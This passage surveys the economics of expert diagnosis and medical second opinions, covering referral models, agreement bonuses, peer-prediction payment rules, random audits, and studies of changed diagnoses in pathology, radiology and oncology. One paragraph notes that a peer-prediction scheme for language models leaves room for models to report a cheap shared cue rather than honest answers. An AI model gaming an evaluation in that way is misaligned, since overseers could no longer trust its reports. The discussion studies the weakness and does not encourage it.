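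The second expert has no such opportunity. He makes 110 on an easy case, and the first expert could make 160 on it, so it looks as if they could strike a deal at 130. But the second expert would then send his complicated cases too, since he makes only 10 on those. The first expert cannot tell them apart and refuses to pay. With nobody to refer to, the second expert has no use for a diagnosis and doesn't attempt one. Grassi and Ma find exactly this in the general model: only one expert makes an effort and refers. (If each expert's cost advantage is large enough, both may refer.)

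This example assumes that effort reveals the truth. In Grassi and Ma's model, effort shows only how likely a case is to be complicated, and the outcome is inefficient. The second expert pays the same price for every case he is sent, based on their average cost, which is too little for borderline cases. The first expert therefore keeps some cases that the second could have handled more cheaply, and he has less reason to investigate.

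If the two experts join one organization, it can charge the referring expert for whatever the other spends on the client. He then sends each client to whichever of them can do the work at lower cost. But the expert who receives the referral no longer pays his own costs, so he stops trying to keep them down. An organization therefore does better than the market only when trying to keep costs down would save little. Grassi and Ma connect this to the Accountable Care Organizations that Medicare's administrators have encouraged American doctors and hospitals to form, and note that payments for referrals are uncommon in medicine. A hospital specialist may therefore get complicated patients from colleagues who had no financial reason to find out how complicated the cases were.

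Liu and Ma show that an expert can know too much, whereas in the discussion so far more diagnosis has been better, provided somebody pays for it. For example, a car may have one of four equally likely faults. Repairing them is worth 200, 500, 800 and 900 to the customer and costs the garage 100, 350, 650 and 1,000, so all but the last are worth repairing. A mechanic whose test shows only whether a fault is worth repairing can offer to fix any of the first three for 500, the average value of those repairs to the customer, and the customer accepts.

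A mechanic who knows which fault the car has will refuse to do a repair for 500 if it costs him 650. The customer knows this, so she concludes from any offer that she has one of the two smaller faults, which are worth 350 on average to fix, and pays no more than that. The third fault goes unrepaired. He could ask for 800 when he finds the third fault, but he could also ask for 800 when he finds a loose wire, so she would have to turn him down some of the time to deter him from lying.

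Liu and Ma therefore conclude that an expert should acquire coarse information even if perfect information is free. They assume that the customer sees which instrument the expert uses but cannot read the result. Their example is a dentist who takes either an ordinary X-ray or a more accurate 3D scan. This assumption is strong when the worry is that the expert made no effort to diagnose, because a patient can see a scanner in the room but does not know how long the dentist spent on the image.

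### Measuring how hard clinicians look

Researchers can observe effort directly by sending patients to doctors when the researchers already know the illness being presented. In *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery*, Das, Holla and colleagues (2016) did this in Madhya Pradesh, India, by training local people to present the same symptoms at every clinic. The three cases were unstable angina with chest pain, asthma, and dysentery in a child at home, described by the father. After each visit, the researchers recorded its length and how many items the provider had covered on a checklist of recommended questions and examinations.

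Providers in public clinics spent about two and a half minutes with these patients and covered about 16% of the checklist. Private providers, most of whom had no medical qualification, spent about a minute and a half longer and covered about 23%. They recommended a correct treatment as often as the public providers did. Their extra effort seems to have made up for their lack of training, in part because the public providers made so little effort.

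A comparison between public and private providers cannot separate effort from knowledge, because different people work in each sector. Das and colleagues therefore also sent their patients to doctors who worked in both a public clinic and their own private practice. These doctors did better in their private practices on every measure of quality, including time, checklist items and correct treatment. Their medical knowledge was the same in both places, so the difference must come from effort.

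This fits the idea that experts put more effort into diagnosis when they have a financial reason to. Private doctors can lose income if patients go elsewhere, while public doctors receive their salaries regardless, and Das and colleagues found that public salaries were unrelated to the quality of care. In the private market, higher prices went with more complete checklists and more correct treatment, but also with more unnecessary treatment. Paying experts more when they sell more can increase both diagnostic effort and overtreatment. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model doesn't capture this overtreatment because no expert in it gains by selling one repair instead of another.

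Das and Hammer (2007), in *Money for nothing*, had earlier found a similar gap between knowledge and practice among doctors in Delhi. They asked the doctors what they would do for a hypothetical patient with given symptoms, then observed them at work a month later. The doctors did less for real patients than they had said they would. Those who knew more also did more, but the gap was wider among salaried public doctors than among private doctors who charged for each visit. Private doctors with poor qualifications gave better care on average than better-qualified public ones. The gap was probably larger on an ordinary day, because the doctors knew they were being observed and most people work a little harder when watched.

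These findings affect how much a patient can expect to gain from a second opinion. Suppose two public doctors each cover 16% of the checklist. If they choose their questions independently, the two visits together cover about 29% of it. If both ask the same two or three questions that doctors in a hurry always ask, the visits together still cover only 16%, and the second doctor's agreement adds no information. The second doctor's credentials indicate what he knows, but it may matter more to the patient how much time he has set aside for her and whether he starts from his own examination or from the first doctor's notes.

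## Paying experts when their reports agree

A customer who buys only after two diagnoses match rewards the mechanics for agreeing. An insurer or a hospital can write the same reward into a contract by hiring two experts, keeping them apart, and paying each a bonus if their reports agree. If it hired one expert and couldn't learn the truth before paying, it could base the pay only on that expert's own report. Azrieli (2022), in *Delegated expertise*, finds that an employer who can't learn the truth before paying typically can't motivate a lone expert to gather information, but can motivate several by basing each one's pay on all the reports.

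Some organisations already reward agreement. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) describes a 2013 pilot at the US National Science Foundation in which grant applicants ranked each other's proposals, and an applicant's own proposal did worse if his rankings differed from the group's. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, an employer can give several workers the same task and pay only those whose answers match.

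### How large the bonus must be

Suppose an insurer asks two doctors whether a patient needs an operation, and half of such patients do. A doctor who examines the patient carefully is right 80% of the time, while one who guesses is right 50%. The examination takes time and effort that the doctor values at 9. The two doctors' errors are independent.

Two careful doctors agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so they agree 68% of the time. A guesser agrees with a careful doctor 50% of the time. If the other doctor is careful, being careful too raises a doctor's chance of the bonus by 18 percentage points. The bonus must therefore be at least 9/0.18, or 50.

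At that bonus, a careful doctor collects 34 on average and keeps 25 after the cost of the examination. If the insurer could find out the truth and pay for correct answers instead, care would raise the chance of payment from 50% to 80%. A bonus of 30 would be enough, and the insurer would pay each doctor 24 on average, which is 10 less.

If the doctors tend to make the same mistakes, the bonus can be smaller. At an error correlation of 0.5, careful doctors agree 84% of the time, and a bonus of about 26 is enough. But they are both wrong three times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, so the insurer saves on the bonus but gets less useful opinions. If it chooses doctors by how often they agree, it will also favour pairs who make the same mistakes.

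A plain bonus for agreement fails to motivate effort when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 80% of patients need the operation and a careful examination gives the right answer 80% of the time. A careful doctor then says "operate" for 68% of patients (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A colleague who always says "operate" without examining anyone will agree with her 68% of the time, exactly as often as a careful colleague would, so no bonus, however large, makes the examination worthwhile.

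The insurer can fix this by paying more when the doctors agree on the rarer answer. In the example, it can pay 50 when both say "operate" and about 106 when both say "don't operate". Careful doctors then do at least as well as those who always give one answer, though the average payment rises from 34 to 43. Azrieli proves that, for yes/no questions, the cheapest contract pays experts only when all their reports match.

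He also finds that an employer often does better to divide the work unevenly. On an even question, an employer whose experts are right 87.5% and 62.5% of the time can follow the better one and be right 87.5% of the time, while an employer whose two experts are each right 75% of the time will be right only 75% of the time. The employer still needs the weaker expert's report to compare with the better expert's answer.

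### Two doctors and one referral letter

Both doctors receive the same referral letter, which gives the family doctor's opinion on whether the patient needs surgery. If both copy that opinion, their reports always agree, and each earns 50 with no effort, twice what a careful doctor keeps. The insurer pays 100 in total and learns only the family doctor's opinion, which it could have read in the letter.

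The doctors don't have to plan this. A doctor who expects her colleague to follow the letter does best to follow it too, since an examination would cost her 9 and could only make her disagree. Azrieli shows that this problem exists under any contract based only on reports. If the other experts' reports don't depend on the patient's condition, an expert gains nothing by making hers depend on it. So there is always an equilibrium in which no expert makes any effort, meaning that no expert would gain by being the only one to change what she does.

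He suggests that experts who cannot talk to each other may find it hard to settle on the same answer without examining the case, and that they can coordinate on the truth. That is plausible for two strangers facing a question with no obvious answer, but much less so when a letter in the file suggests one.

*Collusion and Delegated Expertise* compares one expert who collects two pieces of evidence with two experts who collect one each. In its model, two experts are better if they act separately, but one is better if experts can collude with each other and with the employer.

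### Paying for a good prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, looked for a payment rule that would make people report an unusual experience honestly. In their example, half of all products are good. A good product pleases 85% of the people who rate it, and a poor one pleases 45%. A rater who is disappointed suspects the product is poor, but she still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next rater will be pleased. If she earns a bonus for agreeing with the next rater, she will say she was pleased.

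Under peer prediction, a rater earns more if her report helps to predict the next rater's report. A central office turns her report into a forecast, which gives the next rater a 54% chance of being pleased if the first rater says she was disappointed and a 71% chance if she says she was pleased. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next rater's actual report. A disappointed rater scores −0.69 on average if she tells the truth, compared with −0.75 if she lies, because the lie produces a forecast that she doesn't believe.

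The office can add a constant so that nobody receives a negative payment, and multiply all the scores until a careful evaluation is worth the effort. The raters do not need to do this arithmetic, but they need to trust the office to do it properly.

This rule makes honesty an equilibrium, but not the only one. If every rater claims to be pleased, each scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when all are honest. In the insurer's case, where both answers are equally likely, the rule amounts to a fixed reward for agreement. That reward must again be 50 to make an examination worth 9, so doctors who copy the letter still earn more.

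Miller and colleagues recognised that raters might collude, and suggested waiting until all reports are in before choosing at random which ones to compare, and calling in an outside expert if the pattern looks suspicious. The random choice doesn't help when every doctor has read the same letter. They also suggested taking each rater's payment out of another's, so that the group cannot gain. But then three careful doctors would on average receive nothing for their three examinations, leaving them worse off than three who copied the letter and examined no one.

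Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which groups of players repeated a game in real time. According to a later review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), players soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid better. They were less truthful than players whose pay did not depend on their reports.

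The result is a limited warning about paying for agreement. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that the players only had to report a signal they had been shown, which took little effort, and that nobody had told them honesty was an equilibrium. The experiment therefore tested whether people honestly report what they already know. A flat fee produced more honest reports, but it gives a doctor no reason to examine anyone. Other experiments have found truthful reporting under rules that pay for agreement.

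### Subtracting the agreement that habit would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use the fact that experts usually judge many cases to separate informed agreement from habit. In the simplest version of their rule, two doctors share one patient, and each also sees patients the other does not. A doctor scores 1 if her report on the shared patient matches her colleague's. The insurer then picks one patient only she saw and one only her colleague saw, and subtracts 1 if the reports on these two patients match.

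Doctors who always say "operate" match in both comparisons and score 0. Doctors who toss coins match half the time in each, so they average 0 too. On the even question, careful doctors average 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, so at 50 a point they earn 9, which just covers the cost of the examination. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays any expert more.

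The rule has practical drawbacks. A single score can be −1, and then the doctor owes the insurer 50. If the insurer adds 50 to every payment to prevent this, the average payment is 59, compared with 34 under the plain bonus. The reward for care also shrinks when one answer is rare. If 1% of patients need the operation, a careful doctor averages only about 0.007 points, so each point would have to be worth about 1,260.

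In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several payment rules on three million assessments that students made of each other's work on edX, an online course platform. The simulation can show what students would have earned for the grades they gave, but not how they would have graded if they had been paid under these rules.

### Why a shared cue defeats these rules

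Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that an expert who makes no effort knows nothing about the case. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that this is rarely true. A student grading another's essay can see its length, formatting and grammar at a glance, and so can every other grader. The graders can use these features to agree, even if the features have nothing to do with the essay's quality.

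The referral letter works the same way. Suppose the letters recommend surgery for half of the patients and both doctors copy the recommendations. The doctors agree about every shared patient, but their reports on different patients match only half the time. They score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, well above the 0.18 that careful doctors score.

| What both doctors do | Agree on the shared patient | Left after effort, plain bonus of 50 | Left after effort, many-task rule at 50 a point |
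|---|---|---|---|
| Examine carefully | 68% | 25 | 0 |
| Guess at random | 50% | 25 | 0 |
| Always say "operate" | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| Copy the letter | 100% | 50 | 25 |

Paying a little more than 50 would break the tie between examining and guessing, but copying would still pay best.

Gao and colleagues prove a general version. For any rule that calculates pay from the reports alone and doesn't require the employer to know in advance how honest reports would be distributed, there are circumstances in which all the experts do better by reporting an effortless cue than by doing the work. For example, if graders' impressions of grammar agree with each other exactly as often as their careful judgements of quality do, the two sets of reports look the same, so the rule must pay the same for both. Graders who look only at the grammar then do better because they save themselves the reading.

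An employer who knows more about the experts can do somewhat better. In one of Azrieli's examples, two experts who are each right 75% of the time each receive 10 if their reports agree. Honest experts average 5.625 after subtracting the cost of their effort, while experts who make no effort and agree on a report beforehand get 10. Azrieli then adds a third possible report. The first expert earns slightly more than 10 by choosing it when the second reports "black", and the second earns slightly more than 10 by choosing it when the first reports "white". Whichever colour they agree on, one of them gains by breaking the agreement. With small adjustments to the other payments, honest work pays more than any equilibrium without effort.

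The same temptation should stop two doctors from copying a letter they have both read, since each knows what the other will say, but it would not stop them from reporting quick impressions that agree about as often as careful findings do. Whoever sets the payments also needs to know how accurate the experts are and what effort costs them, and the experts may not understand what the third report is for.

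Researchers have also applied peer prediction to language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model by how much its answer helps to predict other models' answers, and proves that no equilibrium gives any model a higher expected payoff than honest answering. The proof assumes that each model has one true answer, which it can either report or change. It therefore does not address the objection about shared cues, which arises when models could instead report a second signal that takes less effort to obtain.

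### Checking a few answers against the truth

Gao and colleagues propose getting a trusted evaluation of a few randomly chosen cases. An expert's pay depends on whether she matches the trusted evaluation in those cases and is fixed in the rest. Because her pay no longer depends on what the other experts do, careful and honest work is her best choice even if everyone else is copying, provided the checks are frequent enough.

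Suppose the insurer checks 10% of cases and pays a doctor 300 each time a check shows that she was right. If the letter is right 50% of the time, an examination raises her chance of being right to 80%. The examination is worth 0.10 × 0.30 × 300 = 9 to her, which just covers its cost. If the letter is right 70% of the time, the examination adds only 10 points, so the insurer has to check 30% of cases. If the letter is right as often as the examination, the doctor gains nothing by examining, however many cases the insurer checks.

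Gao and colleagues show that keeping the agreement bonus of 50 for the cases that nobody checks makes things worse, because it rewards doctors for copying when their colleagues copy. With a worthless letter, the insurer in the example would have to check about 24% of cases before two careful doctors earned more than two copiers, and about 30% before a doctor who expected her colleague to copy would examine the patient herself. Without the bonus, checking 10% is enough. The theorem by Gao and colleagues covers every peer-prediction rule they knew of that works without advance knowledge of how reports are distributed.

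Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful, because an employer with thousands of cases can verify only a tiny fraction of them. The two papers differ mainly over how large a reward the employer can offer. Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost the employer nothing, as is true of grades, and report that a grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class. If the insurer checks only 1% of cases, the prize for a correct answer has to be 3,000 instead of 300. The insurer could afford this, since the average payment is still 24, but many doctors would dislike having so much of their income depend on a few cases.

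The insurer also has to find the trusted answer. If a patient has the operation, the removed tissue may show whether it was needed. Patients who do not have it provide no such evidence, so checking only the operations would never expose a doctor who wrongly advised against surgery. A fair check needs a random sample of all patients and an examiner who has not read the referral letter.

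## How often a second opinion changes the diagnosis

Finding out which doctor was right takes time and money, so most studies of second opinions count changed diagnoses instead. A changed diagnosis is a final diagnosis that differs from the first one, whether or not it is more accurate. Between 1.4% and 87% of diagnoses change, depending on the study. Much of that range comes from differences in which patients get a second opinion and what the researchers count as a change, though some first doctors surely make more mistakes than others.

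### Patients with unexplained symptoms

In April 2017 Mayo Clinic announced that "as many as 88 percent" of patients who come for a second opinion go home with a new or refined diagnosis. The figure comes from *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), a study of 286 patients referred by primary care providers to the clinic's general internal medicine division in 2009 and 2010. The researchers compared the diagnosis on each referral with the clinic's final diagnosis. The two were the same for 36 patients (12%). The clinic refined the diagnosis for 188 (66%) and reached a distinctly different one for 62 (21%).

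The 88% headline figure is misleading because it combines the last two groups, refined and mistaken diagnoses. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed, study says* reported that the 188 diagnoses later refined were at least partly correct. A family doctor often refers a patient because she hasn't finished the diagnosis. If she writes "joint pain, probably inflammatory" and a specialist identifies the type of arthritis, the specialist has refined her diagnosis without correcting an error.

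Even the 21% doesn't apply to ordinary visits to the doctor, because the study covered referrals, which it describes as "ambiguous, uncertain, and undiagnosed problems". James Naessens, who led it, told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "It's not going to be 20 percent wrong every time". The sample included every referral from nurse practitioners and physician assistants but only an equal number from physicians, chosen at random. This probably matters little, since the results did not differ significantly between types of provider.

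A more serious problem is that the clinic used its own final diagnosis as the standard. If its specialists replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, the comparison would count this as the family doctor's error. If both made the same mistake, the case would count among the 12% confirmed. The specialists were probably right more often, since they saw the patient later and could order more tests, but the study cannot show how much more often.

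In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020) studied 173 patients referred by their doctors to a similar clinic in Utrecht for a second opinion. Only 13% received a new diagnosis. This figure is more fairly compared with the Mayo study's 21%, which excludes diagnoses that were merely refined. The Utrecht doctors still started a new treatment for 56% of patients, including about half of those whose diagnosis stayed the same.

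### Patients who ask for themselves

Meyer, Singh and Graber (2015), in *Evaluation of outcomes from a national patient-initiated second-opinion program*, examined 6,791 second opinions patients requested in 2011 and 2012. Best Doctors, the company that ran the program, offered them free as an employee benefit. Its staff collected each patient's full medical records and sent the unresolved questions to a specialist. Only 35% of the patients were mainly concerned about the diagnosis, while 41% wanted help choosing a treatment.

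The second opinion changed the diagnosis in 14.8% of cases and the treatment in 37.4%, including 10.6% in which it changed both. About 42% of patients therefore had at least one change, and for most of them only the treatment changed.

Nurses recorded whether each second opinion confirmed, clarified or changed the first, and physicians estimated how much it mattered. The physicians judged the effect on the diagnosis to be moderate or major in 20.9% of cases, and the effect on treatment in 30.7%. The 20.9% is higher than the share of diagnoses recorded as changed, so in at least 6% of cases the physicians saw a moderate or major effect on the diagnosis where the nurses had not recorded a change. In these cases the specialist had presumably clarified the diagnosis.

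Meyer and colleagues did not determine how often the second opinions were correct or whether patients did better as a result. Of the patients who answered a survey, 95% were satisfied but only 61% planned to follow the advice, so many of the recommended changes may never have affected treatment.

The program changed 5.1% of diagnoses and 27.0% of treatments among the 588 patients with cancer or blood disorders, according to Jahanzeb. A Dutch lung cancer study in the same review found discrepancies in 9% of diagnoses and 37% of treatment recommendations. A biopsy often establishes the diagnosis, but doctors can still disagree about whether to operate, give drugs or wait.

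### Every slide that arrives

Many hospitals have their own pathologists re-examine the slides of any patient who arrives for treatment with a diagnosis from elsewhere, even if nobody doubts the diagnosis. *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital* (1999) reports that pathologists at Johns Hopkins reviewed 6,171 such cases between April 1995 and December 1996 and changed the diagnosis in 86, or 1.4%.

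At Johns Hopkins, a second opinion changed the diagnosis for one patient in 72, and the change could determine whether the patient needed a major operation. According to California Healthline's *SECOND OPINIONS*, 23% of the changed diagnoses (about 20 patients) went from clearly malignant to clearly benign, and 5% (about 4 patients) went from clearly benign to clearly malignant. An earlier Johns Hopkins study found that a second reading spared 6 of 535 prostate patients surgery and saved nearly $2 for every dollar it cost.

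The 1.4% is not the first pathologists' error rate, however. The review could catch many of the cancers they had wrongly reported but few of those they had missed, because a patient whose pathologist missed a cancer usually goes home and never reaches a large cancer hospital.

Pathologists at the University of Iowa found a similar rate when they reviewed 5,629 cases from other hospitals. They had a major disagreement with the first diagnosis, one that could significantly change treatment or prognosis, in 132 cases (2.3%). In 68 cases (1.2%), the second reading did change how doctors managed the patient. They recorded minor disagreements in another 507 cases (9.0%).

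### Why the rates differ

The gap between 2.3% in the Iowa study and 21% in the Mayo study is partly due to which patients were included. The Mayo patients needed a specialist because nobody had fully explained their illness, while the Iowa study covered every patient who arrived with a slide. Voluntary and mandatory second-opinion programs for surgery in the United States differed in the same way.

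A second opinion may be more likely to change the diagnosis when a doctor asks for it than when a patient does. Jahanzeb cites a study of 684 men with prostate biopsies in which the diagnosis changed in 41% of cases when the urologist had requested the second opinion and in 25% when the patient had. A urologist may ask because the slide doesn't fit the other findings, while a patient may just want reassurance before an operation.

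The rate of changed diagnoses can depend as much on the definition of a change as on the choice of patients, as the next table shows. In Iowa, the rate for the same 5,629 cases is 11%, 2.3% or 1.2%, depending on what counts as a change.

| Cases | Any difference | Major difference | Changed management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 primary care referrals to the Mayo Clinic | 87% | 21% | – |
| Slides from 259 women with gynaecological cancer | 34% | 6.9% | – |
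| 5,629 cases reviewed in Iowa | 11% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 4,239 pathology cases reviewed in 2018 | – | about 4.7% | about 1% |
| 6,171 cases reviewed at Johns Hopkins | – | 1.4% | – |

The gynaecological figures come from *Relevance of minor discrepancies at second pathology review in gynaecological cancer*, and the 2018 figures from *Assessing the value of second opinion pathology review*. The Mayo study's "distinctly different" diagnoses are listed under major differences, though its researchers did not judge whether the differences mattered for treatment.

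Johns Hopkins used the strictest definition, counting a changed diagnosis only if it led to a major change in treatment or prognosis. It left out changes in a tumour's grade (how abnormal the cells look) or stage (how far it has spread). At the other extreme, Stanford doctors who gave online second opinions to 657 cancer patients recommended "at least a minor change" more than half the time, according to Cancer Today.

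The rate also depends on how hard the case is. At Johns Hopkins it was 9.5% for serosal surfaces (the linings around organs such as the lungs), 5.1% for the female reproductive tract, 0.6% for the lung and zero for endocrine organs. The 5.1% is close to the 6.9% in the table for gynaecological cancers, which suggests that the organs involved explain much of the difference between that study and the overall Johns Hopkins figure. Harder cases raise the rate for scans too. In *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology*, 26% of 2,326 second readings differed from the first in a clinically important way. The rate was 36% for cancer cases and about 20% for the rest.

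A second team can also change the diagnosis by looking for something the first team didn't. *The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients* (Garcia, Spruill and colleagues, 2018) followed 70 women through review at a South Carolina cancer centre, where specialists from several fields discussed each case. The diagnosis changed for 30 of them (43%). New biopsies found further cancer in 16 of the 70. Twelve women had never had an ultrasound of the armpit, where breast cancer often spreads first. When the centre scanned them, it found affected lymph nodes in five.

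The first doctors were right that these women had breast cancer, but their diagnoses were incomplete. The benefit came from extra diagnostic effort. Re-reading the original slide, as the pathologists at Johns Hopkins did, would not have found a tumour in a lymph node that nobody had sampled.

### When the second doctor is wrong

Suppose two equally good doctors independently answer a yes/no question, such as whether a growth is cancer, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The results for 100 patients are, on average:

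| First doctor | Second doctor | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 81 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 |

The doctors disagree about 18 of the 100 patients, and the second doctor is wrong about nine of them. A hospital that treated the second opinion as final could truthfully report that it had changed 18% of diagnoses. But it would have corrected nine mistakes and made nine new ones, so ten patients would have the wrong diagnosis, the same number as before.

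With a slightly lower error rate of about 8%, two such doctors would disagree 14.8% of the time, which is how often second opinions changed the diagnosis in the program that Meyer and colleagues studied. The program's specialists were probably better than the first doctors on the questions they answered, but the rate of change alone doesn't show that.

If the second doctor is more accurate, more of the changes are corrections. Suppose she is wrong 5% of the time and the first doctor is wrong 10% of the time. Out of 100 patients, she corrects 9.5 mistakes on average and introduces 4.5. She is still wrong in about a third of the cases where they disagree.

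If two doctors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a second opinion changes 18 diagnoses in 100, and both doctors are wrong about 1 patient in 100. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a second opinion changes only 9 diagnoses in 100, and both doctors are wrong about 5.5 patients.

Patients tend to prefer the second opinion. In an Israeli survey, *Seeking a second medical opinion*, 56% of people who had got a second opinion said it differed from the first, and 91% of those who stated a preference chose the second. They may have been right, because people often go to a better-known specialist the second time. But they had also sought a second opinion because they were unsure about the first, so they were already inclined to prefer the second.

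### Studies that checked the answer later

Some studies of second readings of scans checked disagreements against later evidence, such as tissue from surgery or scans taken months afterwards. *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations* summarises three of the studies in the table, and the fourth is *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management*.

| Scans | How often the second reading mattered or differed | How often it was right |
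|---|---|---|
| MRI for gynaecological cancer | affected management in about 20% of patients | 83% of important disagreements |
| 7,465 brain and spine studies | clinically important difference in 7.7% | more accurate in 84% |
| CT and MRI of 396 patients referred to cancer surgeons | reports disagreed in 41% | 94% of disagreements |
| Head and neck cancer | changed the stage in 56% | 93% of surgical cases |

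These results are well above the 50% we would expect if both readers were equally good, and they are the best evidence that specialists' second opinions usually correct mistakes. In the yes/no example, a second reader who is wrong 2% of the time would be right in about 84% of her disagreements with a first reader who is wrong 10% of the time.

Every 1,000 brain and spine studies would produce 77 important disagreements. If the second reader's 84% accuracy held for all of them, following the second reader would correct about 65 readings and make 12 worse. The hospital could ask a third reader to review only those 77, which would be far cheaper than getting a third opinion on all 1,000.

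The later evidence covers only the cases where readers disagreed, so it does not show how often both missed the same tumour. There is also no specimen to check when a patient has no surgery, so the 93% figure for surgical head and neck cases may not apply to patients whose cancer the second reader judged too widespread to remove.

Most of the other studies did not check which diagnosis was correct. Garcia and colleagues point out that when two pathologists disagree about a tumour, only its later behaviour can show whose reading was more accurate, but their study did not follow the tumours. The new biopsies did confirm that the additional cancers were real. Researchers in Iowa used clinical follow-up to judge how much the major disagreements mattered, but a change in treatment shows only that the patient's doctors believed the second pathologist.

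### What happens to patients and costs

Jahanzeb reported in 2026 that second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in up to 69% of cancer cases, but that the rates varied too widely for firm conclusions. Some of the studies judged opinions against published guidelines. In a German study of 164 patients with breast or gynaecological cancer, 35% of first consultations did not follow the guidelines, and the second opinion improved care in 57% of cases. A guideline is a more independent standard than the second doctor's own view, though two doctors who follow the same guideline will share any mistake in it.

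Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, tried to estimate how second opinions affect patients' health. They reviewed 120 second opinions at their own hospital, a large cancer centre in New York. There were 30 patients for each of four cancers: colorectal, head and neck, lung, and myeloma (a blood cancer). For each type, two of the hospital's specialists judged whether the change in treatment would help a typical patient in that situation.

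They expected 42 patients to do better because of the second opinion and two to do worse. One of these two would get an inferior chemotherapy, and the other had bled from a tumour while waiting for the second opinion. All 42 could expect fewer complications or side effects at some stage, but only 11 could expect a better prognosis. In 29 of the 42 cases, the hospital had confirmed the first diagnosis and changed only the treatment.

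The reviewers estimated these benefits without looking at what happened to the patients. The two specialists in each pair agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of about 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But they worked with the doctors who had given the second opinions. Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues acknowledge that the high agreement may partly reflect the hospital's shared way of practising. If its doctors are too ready to recommend less surgery, for example, neither reviewer is likely to object.

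In this example, 21 of the 42 patients were to have less surgery or none, and only six were to have more. Second opinions can also favour more treatment. In an American survey of men with early prostate cancer, cited by Jahanzeb, urologists recommended surgery to 71% at the first opinion and 91% at the second, including men with low-risk disease. Unless the patients in the two studies needed very different treatment, at least one set of second opinions probably reflects the second doctors' habits as well as the patients' needs.

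Fewer studies measure cost. A 2021 systematic review by Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues found none on the cost-effectiveness of patient-initiated second opinions, according to Imperial College London's *Patient-initiated second medical opinions in healthcare*. The New York team has since priced the treatment plans of its 120 patients at 2024 rates. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *A Second Opinion Can Reduce Cancer Costs and Improve Care* reports that, of the 43 plans that changed, 31 became cheaper, seven became more expensive and five cost the same. The average saving across all 120 patients was about $15,000.

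The average saving per patient is misleading for most cancers because nearly three-quarters of the total came from the 30 myeloma patients, at about $43,000 each. For colorectal and lung cancer, the saving was about $2,500 per patient. In the earlier review, the second opinion had changed treatment for only seven of the myeloma patients, so the saving averaged roughly $180,000 for each of those seven. Six of them switched from drug treatment to observation.

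Observation is much cheaper than drugs while it lasts, but some early forms of myeloma progress and need treatment later. The cost study covered only the first course of treatment. Memorial Sloan Kettering suggests that the true saving could be larger because the right plan at the start prevents expensive problems later, but it could also be smaller if some of the patients under observation eventually needed the drugs.

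## Second readings of breast biopsies and mammograms

Breast cancer screening starts with a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If the image looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. These may include a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a small sample of tissue under a microscope. Other experts can read the same image or slide without involving the patient, so researchers can check the accuracy of second readings in large numbers. They have compared biopsy readings with an expert panel's diagnoses, and mammogram readings with the cancers that doctors found later.

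### Pathologists against an expert panel

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 pathologists in eight American states to each read 60 biopsies from a set of 240, with one slide per biopsy. Three specialists in breast pathology had already read all 240 separately and then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each.

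The four possible diagnoses, from mildest to most serious, were benign tissue, atypia, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) and invasive cancer. Atypia means abnormal cells that raise the risk of a later cancer. DCIS is a growth of malignant-looking cells still confined to the milk ducts, and invasive cancer has spread beyond them.

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | Chose something milder | Chose something more serious |
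|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – |
| All 6,900 readings | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The 75% understates agreement in ordinary practice because the researchers chose many difficult cases. Atypia made up 30% of their biopsies but makes up only 4% to 10% in practice, so the figures for each diagnosis are more useful. The panel called one slide atypia, but nine pathologists called it benign, 13 called it atypia and five called it DCIS. Depending on who read that slide, a woman might hear that nothing was wrong or that she should have surgery.

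The panel's consensus is itself an opinion. Before meeting, the three specialists all gave the same diagnosis for only 180 of the 240 biopsies. Their separate readings matched the eventual consensus 90% of the time overall and 80% of the time for atypia. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' do. Following the patients would not easily settle this, because the biopsy or later treatment may remove the abnormal tissue and change the course of the disease.

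In 17 cases the panel had been split and the participants' most common diagnosis differed from its final one. When the researchers used the participants' diagnosis as the standard in those cases, the results hardly changed. The findings therefore don't depend on the peculiarities of the three panel members. But if the whole profession draws the line between atypia and DCIS in the wrong place, the panel and the participants will have made the same mistake, and the study will have counted it as agreement.

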